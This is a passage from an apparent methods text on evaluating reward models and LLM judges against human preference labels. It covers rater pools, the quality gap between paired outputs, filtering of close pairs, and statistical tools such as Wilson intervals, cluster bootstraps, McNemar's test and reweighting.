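A narrow, trained pool is better for testing whether an evaluator applies a particular standard. Raters with shared instructions are more likely to resolve ambiguous cases in the same way, and specialists can notice errors that most users would miss. Few people outside a scientific field could say which of two hypotheses in it is more novel. But the resulting score applies only to that standard. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT was aligned with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

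With a representative pool, the score instead estimates how often the evaluator would agree with someone drawn from the people who will use or be affected by the model. The choice of pool is likely to matter most when raters disagree about values or taste. In the PRISM survey, most participants agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided about whether it should reflect their values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

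Representative raters can prefer a wrong answer because it sounds right, while trained raters can apply a standard that users dislike. For a medical chatbot, a developer might ask doctors which answer is more accurate and patients which is easier to understand. Reporting alignment accuracy separately for each group would be more informative than pooling the labels, because a pooled score would depend on how many labels each group supplied.

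Labels can also lose the range of views in a diverse pool of raters. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 Malaysians from several ethnic groups and had three of them judge each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or unacceptable. On 79% of the 107 prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three raters. Choosing a single winner on those prompts would have discarded at least one response that most of the raters accepted.

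The 79% alone doesn't support Chua and colleagues' interpretation that several cultural viewpoints coexist. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted each response independently at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one response with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of different viewpoints. The 79% does show how much a forced choice can leave out, even when the raters are diverse.

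Researchers can correct for an unbalanced pool of raters by giving more weight to labels from underrepresented groups, although this makes the estimate less precise. Weighting requires a record of who supplied each label, and it cannot recover the preferences of a group that supplied no labels.

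## How the choice of pairs changes the score

An evaluator's score can change by ten points or more when the same raters judge different pairs. The main cause is the quality gap, which is how much better raters consider one output in a pair than the other. A good evaluator can agree with nearly all raters when the gap is large, because nearly all of them prefer the same output. If the gap is small, raters disagree with one another, so even a perfect evaluator scores little better than chance.

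### Accuracy as a function of the quality gap

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a randomly drawn rater prefers the better of two outputs with probability $\sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the gap between them on the model's scale. An evaluator that always picks the better output therefore agrees with the rater with the same probability.

| Quality gap | Accuracy of an evaluator that always picks the better output | Agreement between two raters |
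|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

This evaluator would score 84% on a test with half its pairs at a gap of 3 and half at a gap of 1. It would score 64% on a test with half at 1 and half at 0.2, even though it always picks the better output on both tests. Real evaluators score even lower on close pairs because they sometimes pick the worse output.

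A small gap in this sense means that the raters are divided, which can happen even when the outputs are very different and every rater has a firm preference.

Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern on MT-Bench in 2023. They used the difference in win rate between two chatbots as a rough measure of the gap between their answers. With ties excluded, GPT-4's agreement with human votes rose from 70% for chatbots with similar win rates to nearly 100% for those furthest apart. The 85% that later papers quote for GPT-4 is an average over such comparisons, and it would have been lower without weak chatbots such as LLaMA-13B. Agreement was well above chance even for chatbots with similar win rates, because two chatbots that win equally often overall can still write answers of very different quality to a given question.

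### Accuracy by strength of preference in Llama 2

Raters can measure the gap more directly by saying how strongly they prefer the output they chose. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Llama 2*, which describes the development of Meta's chatbots of the same name. Raters wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the chatbot, and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). The researchers trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, then tested both on held-out comparisons. The table gives the percentage accuracy for each strength of preference.

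| Reward model and test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Safety model, helpfulness pairs | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |

The helpfulness model was 26 percentage points more accurate on pairs with the clearest difference in helpfulness than on pairs with the smallest. The safety model gained only 12 points on the same pairs, so a clear difference in helpfulness improves accuracy less when a model has been trained to judge something else.

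The overall score depends heavily on how many pairs fall into each column. Suppose a test had 50% significantly better pairs, 30% better, 15% slightly better and 5% negligibly better. The helpfulness model's accuracy would be

$$0.50(80.7) + 0.30(67.5) + 0.15(60.9) + 0.05(54.7) = 72.5\%$$

With a mix of 10%, 20%, 35% and 35%, the average accuracy would be 62.0%. Only the mix differs between the two calculations; the reward model and its accuracy in each column are the same. The reported average of 63.2% is near 62.0%, which suggests that most of Meta's test pairs were close.

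The mix can also change which of two reward models scores higher. Touvron and colleagues trained the helpfulness model to score two responses further apart when the rater's preference was stronger, and tested a small and a large version of this adjustment. The large version was slightly more accurate on pairs where one response was rated significantly better (80.7% against 80.4%) and slightly less accurate where it was rated negligibly better (54.3% against 55.0%). The large version would lead by 0.2 points on the first mix above, and the small version would lead by 0.1 on the second. These leads are too small to matter in practice, but the same reversal can happen with larger differences.

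The helpfulness model's accuracy also varied between datasets. It scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, 75.5% on OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and 80.0% on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. All three scores are higher than its 63.2% on Meta's own pairs, even though its training data included Meta's helpfulness comparisons. The datasets differ in their raters as well as their pairs, so these scores alone can't show how much of the variation comes from the quality gap.

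### Which systems wrote the outputs

Two outputs from the same system tend to be closer in quality than outputs from different systems. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) measured how this affects agreement among people by comparing summaries of Reddit posts. When one model had written both summaries, with a setting that made its output more varied, the researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time. They agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from a model and the other from the person who wrote the post.

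These agreement rates limit how high an evaluator can score, as the earlier section on disagreement explains. If the researchers count as one rater pool, the highest possible score is between 65% and 77% when agreement is 65%, and between 80% and 89% when agreement is 80%. The best possible evaluator would therefore score lower on the first kind of pair than on the second.

Developers don't always have a systematic plan for which models to sample from. Stiennon and colleagues chose what seemed best at the time. In the training data for their first reward model, about half the pairs compared a human-written summary with a model's, and the other half compared two summaries from the same model. The dataset became a standard test for evaluators, and scores on it reflect those choices.

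Comparing only strong systems has a similar effect to taking both outputs from one system. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on answers from 20 leading models. They chose models already trained on human feedback because they expected the answers to be harder to tell apart. After they removed tied votes, the best evaluator, which combined several judges, matched 68.6% of the remaining votes, and GPT-4o alone matched 67.7%.

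GPT-4 matched 87% of Chatbot Arena votes in 2023. Part of the difference from GPT-4o's score is due to counting, because the 87% also leaves out comparisons that GPT-4 called a tie. The rest is probably due to closer pairs, since GPT-4o was the newer judge.

Frick and colleagues also tested whether reward models could tell correct from incorrect answers when one system had written both. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 14 reward models, including a simple baseline, did worse on answers from GPT-4o-mini than on answers from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. The best one, Athene-RM-70B, scored 0.65 on GPT-4o-mini's answers and 0.71 on Gemma's. Some of this difference may come from the questions, because the researchers kept only those that each system sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This probably left harder questions for GPT-4o-mini, the stronger system.

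### Dropping ties and low-confidence labels

Researchers often remove pairs on which the raters had no clear preference. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the closest pairs and raises the score. The Llama 2 results show how large the effect can be. The table gives the helpfulness model's scores on the mix with many close pairs, first unfiltered and then with increasingly strict filters.

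| Pairs kept | Share of the original pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 62.0% |
| Slightly better or stronger | 65% | 66.0% |
| Better or stronger | 30% | 71.9% |
| Significantly better only | 10% | 80.7% |

A study that reports 81% after such a filter and one that reports 62% without it may have tested equally good evaluators.

Removing votes for a particular kind of output can also raise the score. Meta left out of its safety data every comparison in which the rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because its researchers believed that people would prefer the safer response. On the remaining pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, the safety model was 94.3% accurate, compared with 56.9% when both responses were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe. Pairs with one of each made up 18% of the data. If they had made up half, the model's overall accuracy would have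 been about 76% instead of 64.5%.

The 78% that Lee and colleagues reported for their best judge on summarization also depends on a filter. The pairs came from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset, in which raters used a nine-point scale to show how confident they were that one summary was better. Lee and colleagues kept only pairs rated 1, 2, 8 or 9, the two most confident levels in each direction. They did not filter the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs this way, which may partly explain why the judge scored lower on those tasks.

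They compared the 78% with the human-human agreement of 73–77% reported by Stiennon and colleagues, and concluded that the judge "performs well in absolute terms". But Stiennon and colleagues had calculated the human figures on different pairs, in which the same small model (1.3 billion parameters) wrote both summaries. They left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent, but kept the rest however confident the raters were. On these pairs, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (± 4 points), and hired raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (± 2 points). The judge had the easier test, because its pairs came from a wider range of sources and the raters had been confident about all of them.

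Stiennon and colleagues' confidence filter provides a better human benchmark. For each rater, they set a confidence threshold above which they expected the rater's labels to agree with the researchers' labels 80% of the time on average. A researcher who took the judge's place and tried to match a confident rater would therefore have an expected score of 80%. Lee and colleagues' judge scored 78%.

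The two-point difference is too uncertain to show that the judge was worse than a person. Lee and colleagues used the same cut-off for every rater, and nobody measured human agreement on the pairs they sampled. The evidence suggests that the judge predicted a confident rater's choice about as well as another person would. It doesn't support the claim that the judge agreed with people more than people agree with each other.

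Filtering pairs in a way that suits a test set may not be right for training data. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels improved their reward models less than high-confidence labels did, but including them was still better than leaving them out.

### Topics and other subsets

Frick and colleagues reported accuracy separately for many subsets of their Chatbot Arena votes. The table gives the percentages for two reward models, the best combination of judges, and a baseline that nearly always picks the longer answer.

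| Subset | Combined judges | Athene-RM-8B | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Longer-answer baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 68.6 | 64.6 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| Mathematics prompts | 73.6 | 62.9 | 61.6 | 57.5 |
| Coding prompts | 68.0 | 65.2 | 57.9 | 61.4 |
| Hard prompts | 69.5 | 64.4 | 59.1 | 59.7 |
| Easy prompts | 69.6 | 64.5 | 59.6 | 59.2 |
| Similar responses | 68.2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| The shorter answer won | 55.3 | 54.0 | 62.7 | 6.1 |

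The difficulty of the prompt made almost no difference. It is a poor guide to the quality gap between two answers, because a hard question can produce one good answer and one terrible one, while an easy question can produce two good ones.

Scores for similar responses were also close to the overall scores, which is surprising if "similar" means similar in quality. Frick and colleagues don't define "similar". If it means similar in wording or length, the result is easier to understand, because two solutions can be nearly identical except for an error that makes one useless.

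The combined judges were five points more accurate on mathematics than overall, while Athene-RM-8B was nearly two points less accurate. Mathematical answers are often either right or wrong, so raters who know the solution may see a wide gap in quality between the two answers in a pair. An evaluator benefits from that gap only if it can check the answers, which a small reward model may be unable to do.

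In *DualEval*, Li and colleagues also compared Arena's own reward model with a public one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, on the same human votes, and found that the gap between them depended on the topic. Skywork scored 70.8% on mathematics, 65.5% on specialist questions, 59.6% on everyday queries and 57.3% on coding. Arena's model was ahead by about 17 points on mathematics and coding, 15 on everyday queries and only 6 on specialist questions. A test made up mostly of specialist questions would therefore make the two look much closer than a test of coding. Each topic had only 120 to 376 pairs, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

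The last row of the table covers only pairs where the shorter answer won, so the subset depends on how people voted. On these pairs, the combined judges dropped to 55.3%, while Nemotron rose from 25th of 29 evaluators overall to first. Even the best possible evaluator can score badly on such a subset, so these results don't establish that most evaluators are biased towards length and Nemotron is not. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the longer answer in every pair. The best possible evaluator would always choose the longer answer and score 60% overall, but it would score zero on the pairs that the shorter answer won.

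A low score on this subset could therefore come from a bias in the evaluator or from a preference for longer answers among the raters. A fairer test of length bias would select pairs by answer length, without using the votes, and then compare how often the evaluator and the raters choose the longer answer.

### Pairs built to have a known answer

Researchers can construct pairs in which one output is better by design, rather than collecting votes. RewardBench, an influential early test of reward models, contains 2,985 prompts in four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. According to Frick and colleagues, it takes many pairs from MT-Bench and another chatbot evaluation, with preferences checked by hand. It also includes deliberately misleading responses, working code paired with faulty code, and prompts that a chatbot should or should not refuse.

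The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested in 2026 averaged 91% on RewardBench, which leaves little room to tell good judges apart. Frick and colleagues object that such tests often create the worse response artificially, for example by altering a good response or changing the prompt to force a mistake. An evaluator may find these mistakes easier to spot than those language models make on their own. Frick and colleagues tested nine reward models, chosen for their popularity and strong results on RewardBench, and found that they matched only 57% to 67% of the Chatbot Arena votes.

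Frick and colleagues built known-answer pairs from natural mistakes. They took questions from five benchmarks that a program can mark, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. Each of four language models gave 32 answers to every question it was assigned. The researchers discarded most questions that a model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, since a rare correct answer might be a lucky guess. They then paired correct answers with incorrect ones from the same model.

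Accuracy varied far more across these benchmarks than across topics in the human votes. With one prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer on 86% of pairs in mathematics, 81% in general knowledge, 63% in science, 58% in instruction following and 54% in coding. Its average was 68%, almost the same as its 67% on human votes, but the two averages measure different abilities.

An evaluator can score well for the wrong reason even when the correct answer is known, for example by preferring shorter code. On the coding pairs, the baseline that always chose the longer answer was right only 31% of the time, so a rule that always chose the shorter one would have been right about 69% of the time. Only one evaluator in the comparison did better. The researchers had asked the models to write comments explaining each part of their code, to make the answers more varied, and the incorrect programs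 were usually longer than the correct ones.

Also, known-answer pairs measure agreement with people only if people would prefer the correct answer. Frick and colleagues assume that experts always would. But ordinary raters may not notice the mistake, and some correct answers are confusing or unhelpful. OffsetBias, a reward model trained to resist superficial cues, ranked third of 16 evaluators on the known-answer pairs but 26th of 29 on the human votes.

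### Pairs from an older model

A reward model has to score outputs from the language model that developers are currently training, but its test pairs often come from an earlier version. Touvron and colleagues collected comparisons in 14 weekly batches, using newer versions of the chatbot as they became available. The share of pairs that raters marked as negligibly different or unsure rose sharply over time, while the share in which they marked one response as significantly better fell. The researchers attribute this to the chatbot's improvement, which made it harder for raters to choose between two good responses.

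The change in mix would lower a reward model's score even if the model were just as good as before. The drop could be as large as the one between the two earlier mixes, from 72.5% to 62.0%. Developers might think their reward model had got worse, when the pairs had only become closer.

Reward models can also become less reliable as the language model changes. Touvron and colleagues warn that accuracy can quickly degrade on outputs unlike those in the training data, so they collected new comparisons with the latest chatbot before each round of training. Lee and colleagues call this problem staleness. To avoid it, they tried having a judge score the outputs directly during training, without a separate reward model. The judge's accuracy on the new outputs still needs checking, because a judge can also evaluate some kinds of text poorly.

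Reporting accuracy by strength of preference would help separate these two causes. If overall accuracy falls but accuracy stays at 81% on pairs where raters marked one response "significantly better", the likely cause is more close pairs. If accuracy also falls on those pairs, the reward model is probably worse at scoring the new outputs. The comparison isn't perfect, because raters may change what they mean by "significantly" as they get used to better responses.

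### Hard pairs and label noise

When most evaluators score above 90% on a test, using harder pairs may help distinguish them, depending on why the pairs are hard. Some pairs are hard because seeing the difference between the responses takes skill. Others are hard to predict because the raters themselves disagree, and these lower every evaluator's score without showing much about which evaluator is better.

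Suppose a share $c$ of the rater pool prefers the favoured output, and an evaluator picks that output with probability $q$. The evaluator matches a random rater either by picking the favoured output when the rater does, or by picking the other when the rater does:

$$A = qc + (1-q)(1-c) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(2q-1)(2c-1)$$

If two evaluators pick the favoured output with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, their accuracies differ by $(q_1-q_2)(2c-1)$, where $c$ is the share of raters who prefer that output. If one evaluator picks it 90% of the time and the other 70%, their scores differ by 20 percentage points when raters are unanimous. The difference shrinks to about 9 points when 73% of raters prefer the same output and to 2 points when 55% do.

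Close pairs can still be useful if they expose larger differences in skill between evaluators. A simple model shows how these effects balance. Suppose two evaluators estimate the quality gap with normally distributed errors. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the standard deviation of these errors is 1 for the careful evaluator and 2 for the careless one.

| Quality gap | Best possible accuracy | Careful evaluator | Careless evaluator |
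|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 50.8% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 65.8% | 58.8% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 86.3% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 95.1% | 89.2% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.0% |

The careful evaluator's lead is largest, at about 10 points, when the gap is 2. It's only about 2 points at a gap of 4, where both evaluators nearly always choose correctly, and less than half a point at a gap of 0.2, where the raters are almost evenly split. The gap that gives the largest lead would differ for other evaluators, but under this model very close and very clear pairs will always show little difference between them.

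Li and colleagues found a similar effect in tests of chatbots. They used the results of 18 chatbots to estimate each question's difficulty and its sharpness, which is how quickly the chance of success rises with a chatbot's ability. A programming puzzle that only 5 of the 18 solved was very informative, because those five were consistently among the strongest. Puzzles that all or none of the 18 solved did not help to rank them. The most informative 10% of questions alone reproduced the full ranking almost exactly in coding, mathematics and specialist knowledge, with a correlation of at least 0.95.

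Choosing questions by sharpness alone worked nearly as well as the full method, and better than choosing them by difficulty alone. These results come from chatbots answering questions, but the same principle should apply to evaluators comparing pairs of outputs. A contested pair has low sharpness because even a much better evaluator is only slightly more likely to match the label.

The most useful hard pairs are ones that informed people agree on after looking closely. JudgeBench aims for this by using questions with objectively correct answers, and the scores of Norman and colleagues' judges differed far more on it than on MT-Bench. For ordinary preferences, better labels can serve the same purpose. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. When the researchers discussed comparisons, they agreed about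 95% of the time. Some of that agreement may have come from persuasion, but the increase suggests that many disagreements were about details that one person had missed.

Removing every close pair would make the test unlike the comparisons an evaluator will face, especially when it has to choose between outputs from a single strong model. How much mistakes on close pairs matter depends on what the evaluator is for. A test can keep close pairs and still be informative if it reports the accuracy and share of pairs at each strength of preference. Readers can then recalculate the score for the mix of pairs they expect, as with the Llama 2 figures.

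## How many comparisons and raters are needed

An evaluator that scores 75% on one sample of pairs might score 73% or 78% on a second sample from the same source. Collecting more labels reduces this random error, but not the error from asking the wrong people or testing on the wrong kind of pair.

Evaluator A in the section on raters was 74% accurate with its pool as sampled, but 68% accurate if both groups of raters counted equally. Suppose a developer needs the second figure but has only the original, unbalanced sample. With 100 labels, the estimate might be 74% give or take 8.6 points, a range that includes 68%. With 10,000 labels, the margin falls to 0.9 points and the range no longer includes 68%.

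### The standard error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population that nobody sees in full. The standard error measures how far the score would typically vary from one such draw to another. When every comparison counts as 1 or 0, it depends only on the accuracy $A$ and the number of pairs $n$:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}, \qquad \text{95\% interval} = A \pm 1.96 \times SE$$

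For an accuracy of 75% on 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 1000} = 0.0137$. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 72.3% to 77.7%, a margin of 2.7 points. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true accuracy. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

Small samples need a different formula. An evaluator that gets 20 out of 20 right has a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were known exactly. The Wilson interval avoids this by pulling the estimate towards 50%, and in this case gives 84% to 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates tests with 15 to 100 items and recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores. It also cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

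### Pairs that share a prompt or a rater

Both formulas assume that comparisons are independent, which is rarely true of preference data. A ranking of six summaries produces fifteen pairs, and each summary appears in five of them, so one misjudged summary can cause several errors. Each rater also labels many pairs, so an evaluator that favors short answers will repeatedly agree with a rater who also favors them.

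Groups of related comparisons are called clusters. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance, which is the square of the standard error. For clusters of $m$ comparisons each,

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between matches within a cluster. It is 0 if a match on one pair gives no information about the next, and 1 if the evaluator is right on all of a cluster or none of it.

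If the 1,000 pairs come from 100 prompts with ten pairs each, and $\rho$ is 0.2, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$. The 1,000 pairs then give about as much precision as 357 independent ones, and the margin grows from 2.7 points to 4.5. Large clusters widen the margin even when the correlation is weak. If 20 raters label 50 pairs each and $\rho$ is 0.05, the design effect is 3.45 and the margin is 5.0 points.

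Unequal clusters reduce the effective sample size further. When cluster sizes differ, the $m$ in the formula should be the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of comparisons. If one of the 20 raters supplies 400 of the 1,000 labels and the others share the rest, $m$ rises from 50 to 179. At the same correlation, the 1,000 labels give only about as much information as 100 independent ones.

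Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on question-answering tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages, they were 1.62 and 0.86. Neither test involves preferences, but six pairs built from four answers to one prompt have at least as much in common as six questions about one passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. At that rate, a margin reported as 2.7 points should be 4.5 to 6.7.

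### The cluster bootstrap

The design effect is useful for planning, when researchers have to guess $\rho$. Once they have data, they can measure the uncertainty by resampling whole clusters. If both prompts and raters vary, and raters label overlapping sets of prompts, the procedure is:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data. Some prompts will come up twice or more and others not at all.
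2. Draw raters in the same way.
3. Count each label as many times as its prompt came up multiplied by the number of times its rater came up, and calculate the accuracy.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

If every rater wrote their own prompts, as in PRISM, it is enough to resample raters and keep all of each rater's comparisons together.

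The interval accounts only for variation in what is resampled. He et al. resampled items 2,000 times to test whether judges differed from people on software engineering tasks. Their tests account for variation in items but treat the raters as fixed, so a result based on nine students may not hold for nine others. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) shows that differences between models became less significant when its simulations kept track of each rater's habits across items. On one dataset of chatbot safety ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

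A study with only one rater can't estimate how much agreement varies between raters, because it has no other raters to resample. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) validated Claude Opus 4.7 as a judge of claims about users by comparing its labels with one person's on 400 claims. A confidence interval based on those claims would show how well the judge agrees with that person in general. Neither that interval nor 4,000 more claims labeled by the same person would show how well the judge agrees with anyone else.

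The bootstrap also needs a reasonable number of clusters. Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every simulation with fewer than 100 items, and advises against using them for samples that small. The same problem probably arises when 1,000 labels come from only a dozen raters.

### Comparing two evaluators on the same pairs

Developers usually want to know which of two evaluators is better, and they can find out more precisely by testing both on the same pairs. Pairs on which both evaluators match the label, or both miss it, don't help to separate them. With two options and no ties, exactly one evaluator is right whenever their verdicts differ. McNemar's test uses only those pairs. If evaluator A alone is right on $b$ pairs and evaluator B alone is right on $c$, then

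$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level.

Suppose A has 760 correct verdicts on 1,000 pairs and B has 740. The strength of the evidence depends on how often they differ.

| Pairs on which they differ | Only A right | Only B right | $z$ | A's lead, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 120 | 100 | 1.3 | 2.0 ± 2.9 points |
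| 40 | 30 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.0 ± 1.2 points |

Two equally good evaluators that differ on 220 pairs would often produce a lead of 20 by chance. If they differ on only 40 pairs, a lead of at least 20, such as 30 to 10, would be rare. A reader who sees only the two scores can't tell these cases apart. Treating the scores as coming from separate samples gives a margin of 3.8 points on the difference, which makes the clear result in the second row look inconclusive.

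For small samples, Arawjo recommends a version of McNemar's test called mid-p. It calculates the exact probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one, but counts the observed split at half its probability. Neither version is valid if the pairs are clustered. Researchers can instead run the cluster bootstrap on the difference, scoring both evaluators on every resample.

The disagreement rate also determines how large a study has to be. Miller gives a general formula for sample size. For two evaluators whose verdicts differ on a share $d$ of pairs, and whose true accuracies differ by $\delta$, it becomes

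$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{d - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Detecting a two-point lead takes about 780 independent pairs if the evaluators differ on 4% of them and about 4,300 if they differ on 22%. Miller's own example, with different assumptions about the scores, needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference, which led him to suggest at least 1,000 questions for a new test.

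When researchers test many judges and pick the one with the highest score, that score tends to overstate the judge's accuracy. If ten judges all had a true accuracy of 75% and made independent errors on 100 pairs, the best of them would score about 82% on average. In practice judges share many of their errors, so the inflation would be smaller. Testing the winner on new pairs gives an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, adjusts the significance level for claims that one judge beats another to account for every comparison the researchers could have reported.

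### A judge chosen on 20 pairs

In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) developed a way to turn about 20 preference pairs into written instructions for a chatbot. They used GLM-5.1 to judge whether the instructions worked better than training on about 1,000 pairs. They chose this judge by testing it on pairs with known labels from three datasets. It scored 70% on 20 mathematics pairs, 60% on 20 pairs about common misconceptions and 65% on 40 pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They described these scores as "all clearly above chance". Their appendix adds a fourth dataset and scores for a rival judge, GPT-5.5.

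The intervals and probabilities below are new calculations from those scores. Each probability is the chance that a judge choosing by coin toss would do at least as well as GLM-5.1.

| Dataset | Pairs | GLM-5.1 | Wilson 95% interval | Probability by guessing | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20 | 70% | 48–85% | 0.06 | 50% |
| Misconceptions | 20 | 60% | 39–78% | 0.25 | 80% |
| Stack Exchange | 40 | 65% | 50–78% | 0.04 | 65% |
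| General helpfulness | 40 | 75% | 60–86% | 0.001 | 75% |

On the first three datasets, only the Stack Exchange result is significant at the 5% level, and it would not be after a correction for testing three datasets. Guessing would score at least 60% on the dataset with that result about a quarter of the time. The three datasets combined give stronger evidence. GLM-5.1 was right on 52 of 80 pairs, and guessing would do at least that well only about one time in 200. So the judge very likely does better than chance on average, but the data don't show that it does so on each kind of task.

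The case against GPT-5.5 is weaker still. Krishnan and colleagues ruled it out because its 50% on mathematics was indistinguishable from chance, but so was GLM-5.1's 60% on misconceptions. GPT-5.5 got 10 of 20 mathematics pairs right, which gives an interval of 30% to 70%. GLM-5.1 got four more right. Even in the case most favourable to GLM-5.1, where GPT-5.5 was never right when GLM-5.1 was wrong, the mid-p value would be 0.06. GPT-5.5 led by four pairs on misconceptions, and over all four datasets each judge was right on 82 of 120 pairs.

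Choosing GLM-5.1 may have done no harm, since the two judges look equally good overall. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence on the judge was limited, and they gave Wilson intervals for their main results but not for the judge's accuracy. A larger test would have taken little effort. A study needs roughly 70 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that a judge beats guessing if the judge's true accuracy is 65%, and roughly 150 if it is 60%.

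### Reweighting to a stated target

To correct an unbalanced sample, researchers state the target, which is the mix of raters or pairs that the score should represent, and average the groups' accuracies using the target shares. If group $g$ has a target share $t_g$ and supplied a share $s_g$ of the labels, this is the same as giving each of its labels a weight of $w_i = t_g / s_g$. The effective sample size measures the loss of precision by estimating how many equally weighted labels would be as informative:

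$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose evaluator A's 74% came from 1,000 labels, 800 from group 1 and 200 from group 2. To count the groups equally, each group 1 label gets a weight of 0.625 and each group 2 label a weight of 2.5. The corrected accuracy is 68%, with an effective sample size of $1000^2 / 1562.5 = 640$. The margin of error grows from 2.7 points to about 3.6. If group 2 had supplied only 20 of the 1,000 labels, the effective sample size would be 78. These effective sample sizes assume independent labels, and clustering would reduce them further.

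The same method works for types of pair. Converting a Llama 2 score from the mix with many close pairs to the mix with many clear ones would reduce 1,000 pairs to an effective sample size of 331, because each "significantly better" pair would have to count five times.

If a group that supplied no labels makes up 10% of the target population and accuracy for everyone else is 75%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 67.5% to 77.5%, depending on how often the evaluator agrees with that group. A group with only a handful of labels leaves nearly as much uncertainty. Weighting also assumes that the members of a group who took part resemble those who didn't. An older rater who does paid online studies, for example, may not have typical tastes for their age.

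The target shares may be guesses. If group 2 could make up anything from 30% to 70% of future users, evaluator A's accuracy is between 64% and 72%, while evaluator B's is about 71% throughout. A leads slightly at one end of the range and trails by more than six points at the other. When the shares are uncertain, a study should report the whole range, since a single weighted figure would hide how the ranking depends on the assumed shares.

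### More pairs, more raters or more labels per pair

With a fixed budget, buying a second label for an old pair means giving up a new pair. For alignment accuracy, the new pair is usually worth more. Let $V_b$ be the variance between pairs in the share of raters who agree with the evaluator, and $V_w$ the average variance between raters on the same pair. If a budget of $B$ labels pays for $K$ labels on each of $B/K$ pairs, and all raters are different people, the variance of the score is

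$$\frac{K V_b + V_w}{B}$$

This is lowest when $K$ is 1. The table uses an accuracy of 75%, a standard deviation of 20 points between pairs, and 3,000 labels.

| Labels per pair | Pairs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 1.5 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 300 | 2.6 points |

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved that, for a large enough budget, the best chance of identifying the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers generally comes from collecting a single label on each of as many items as possible. This holds even when the alternative is a majority vote over several labels per item, which researchers often use to remove noise. They also checked smaller budgets numerically, over more than four billion combinations of settings, and found no exception.

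Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of giving the correct label. Label errors then shrink the expected gap between two classifiers to 0.4 times its true size. A majority vote of three raters is correct 78.4% of the time, which raises the multiplier to 0.568, an improvement of 1.42 times. Spending the same money on three times as many items helps more, improving precision by $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73 times. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found, using real ratings, that studies with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

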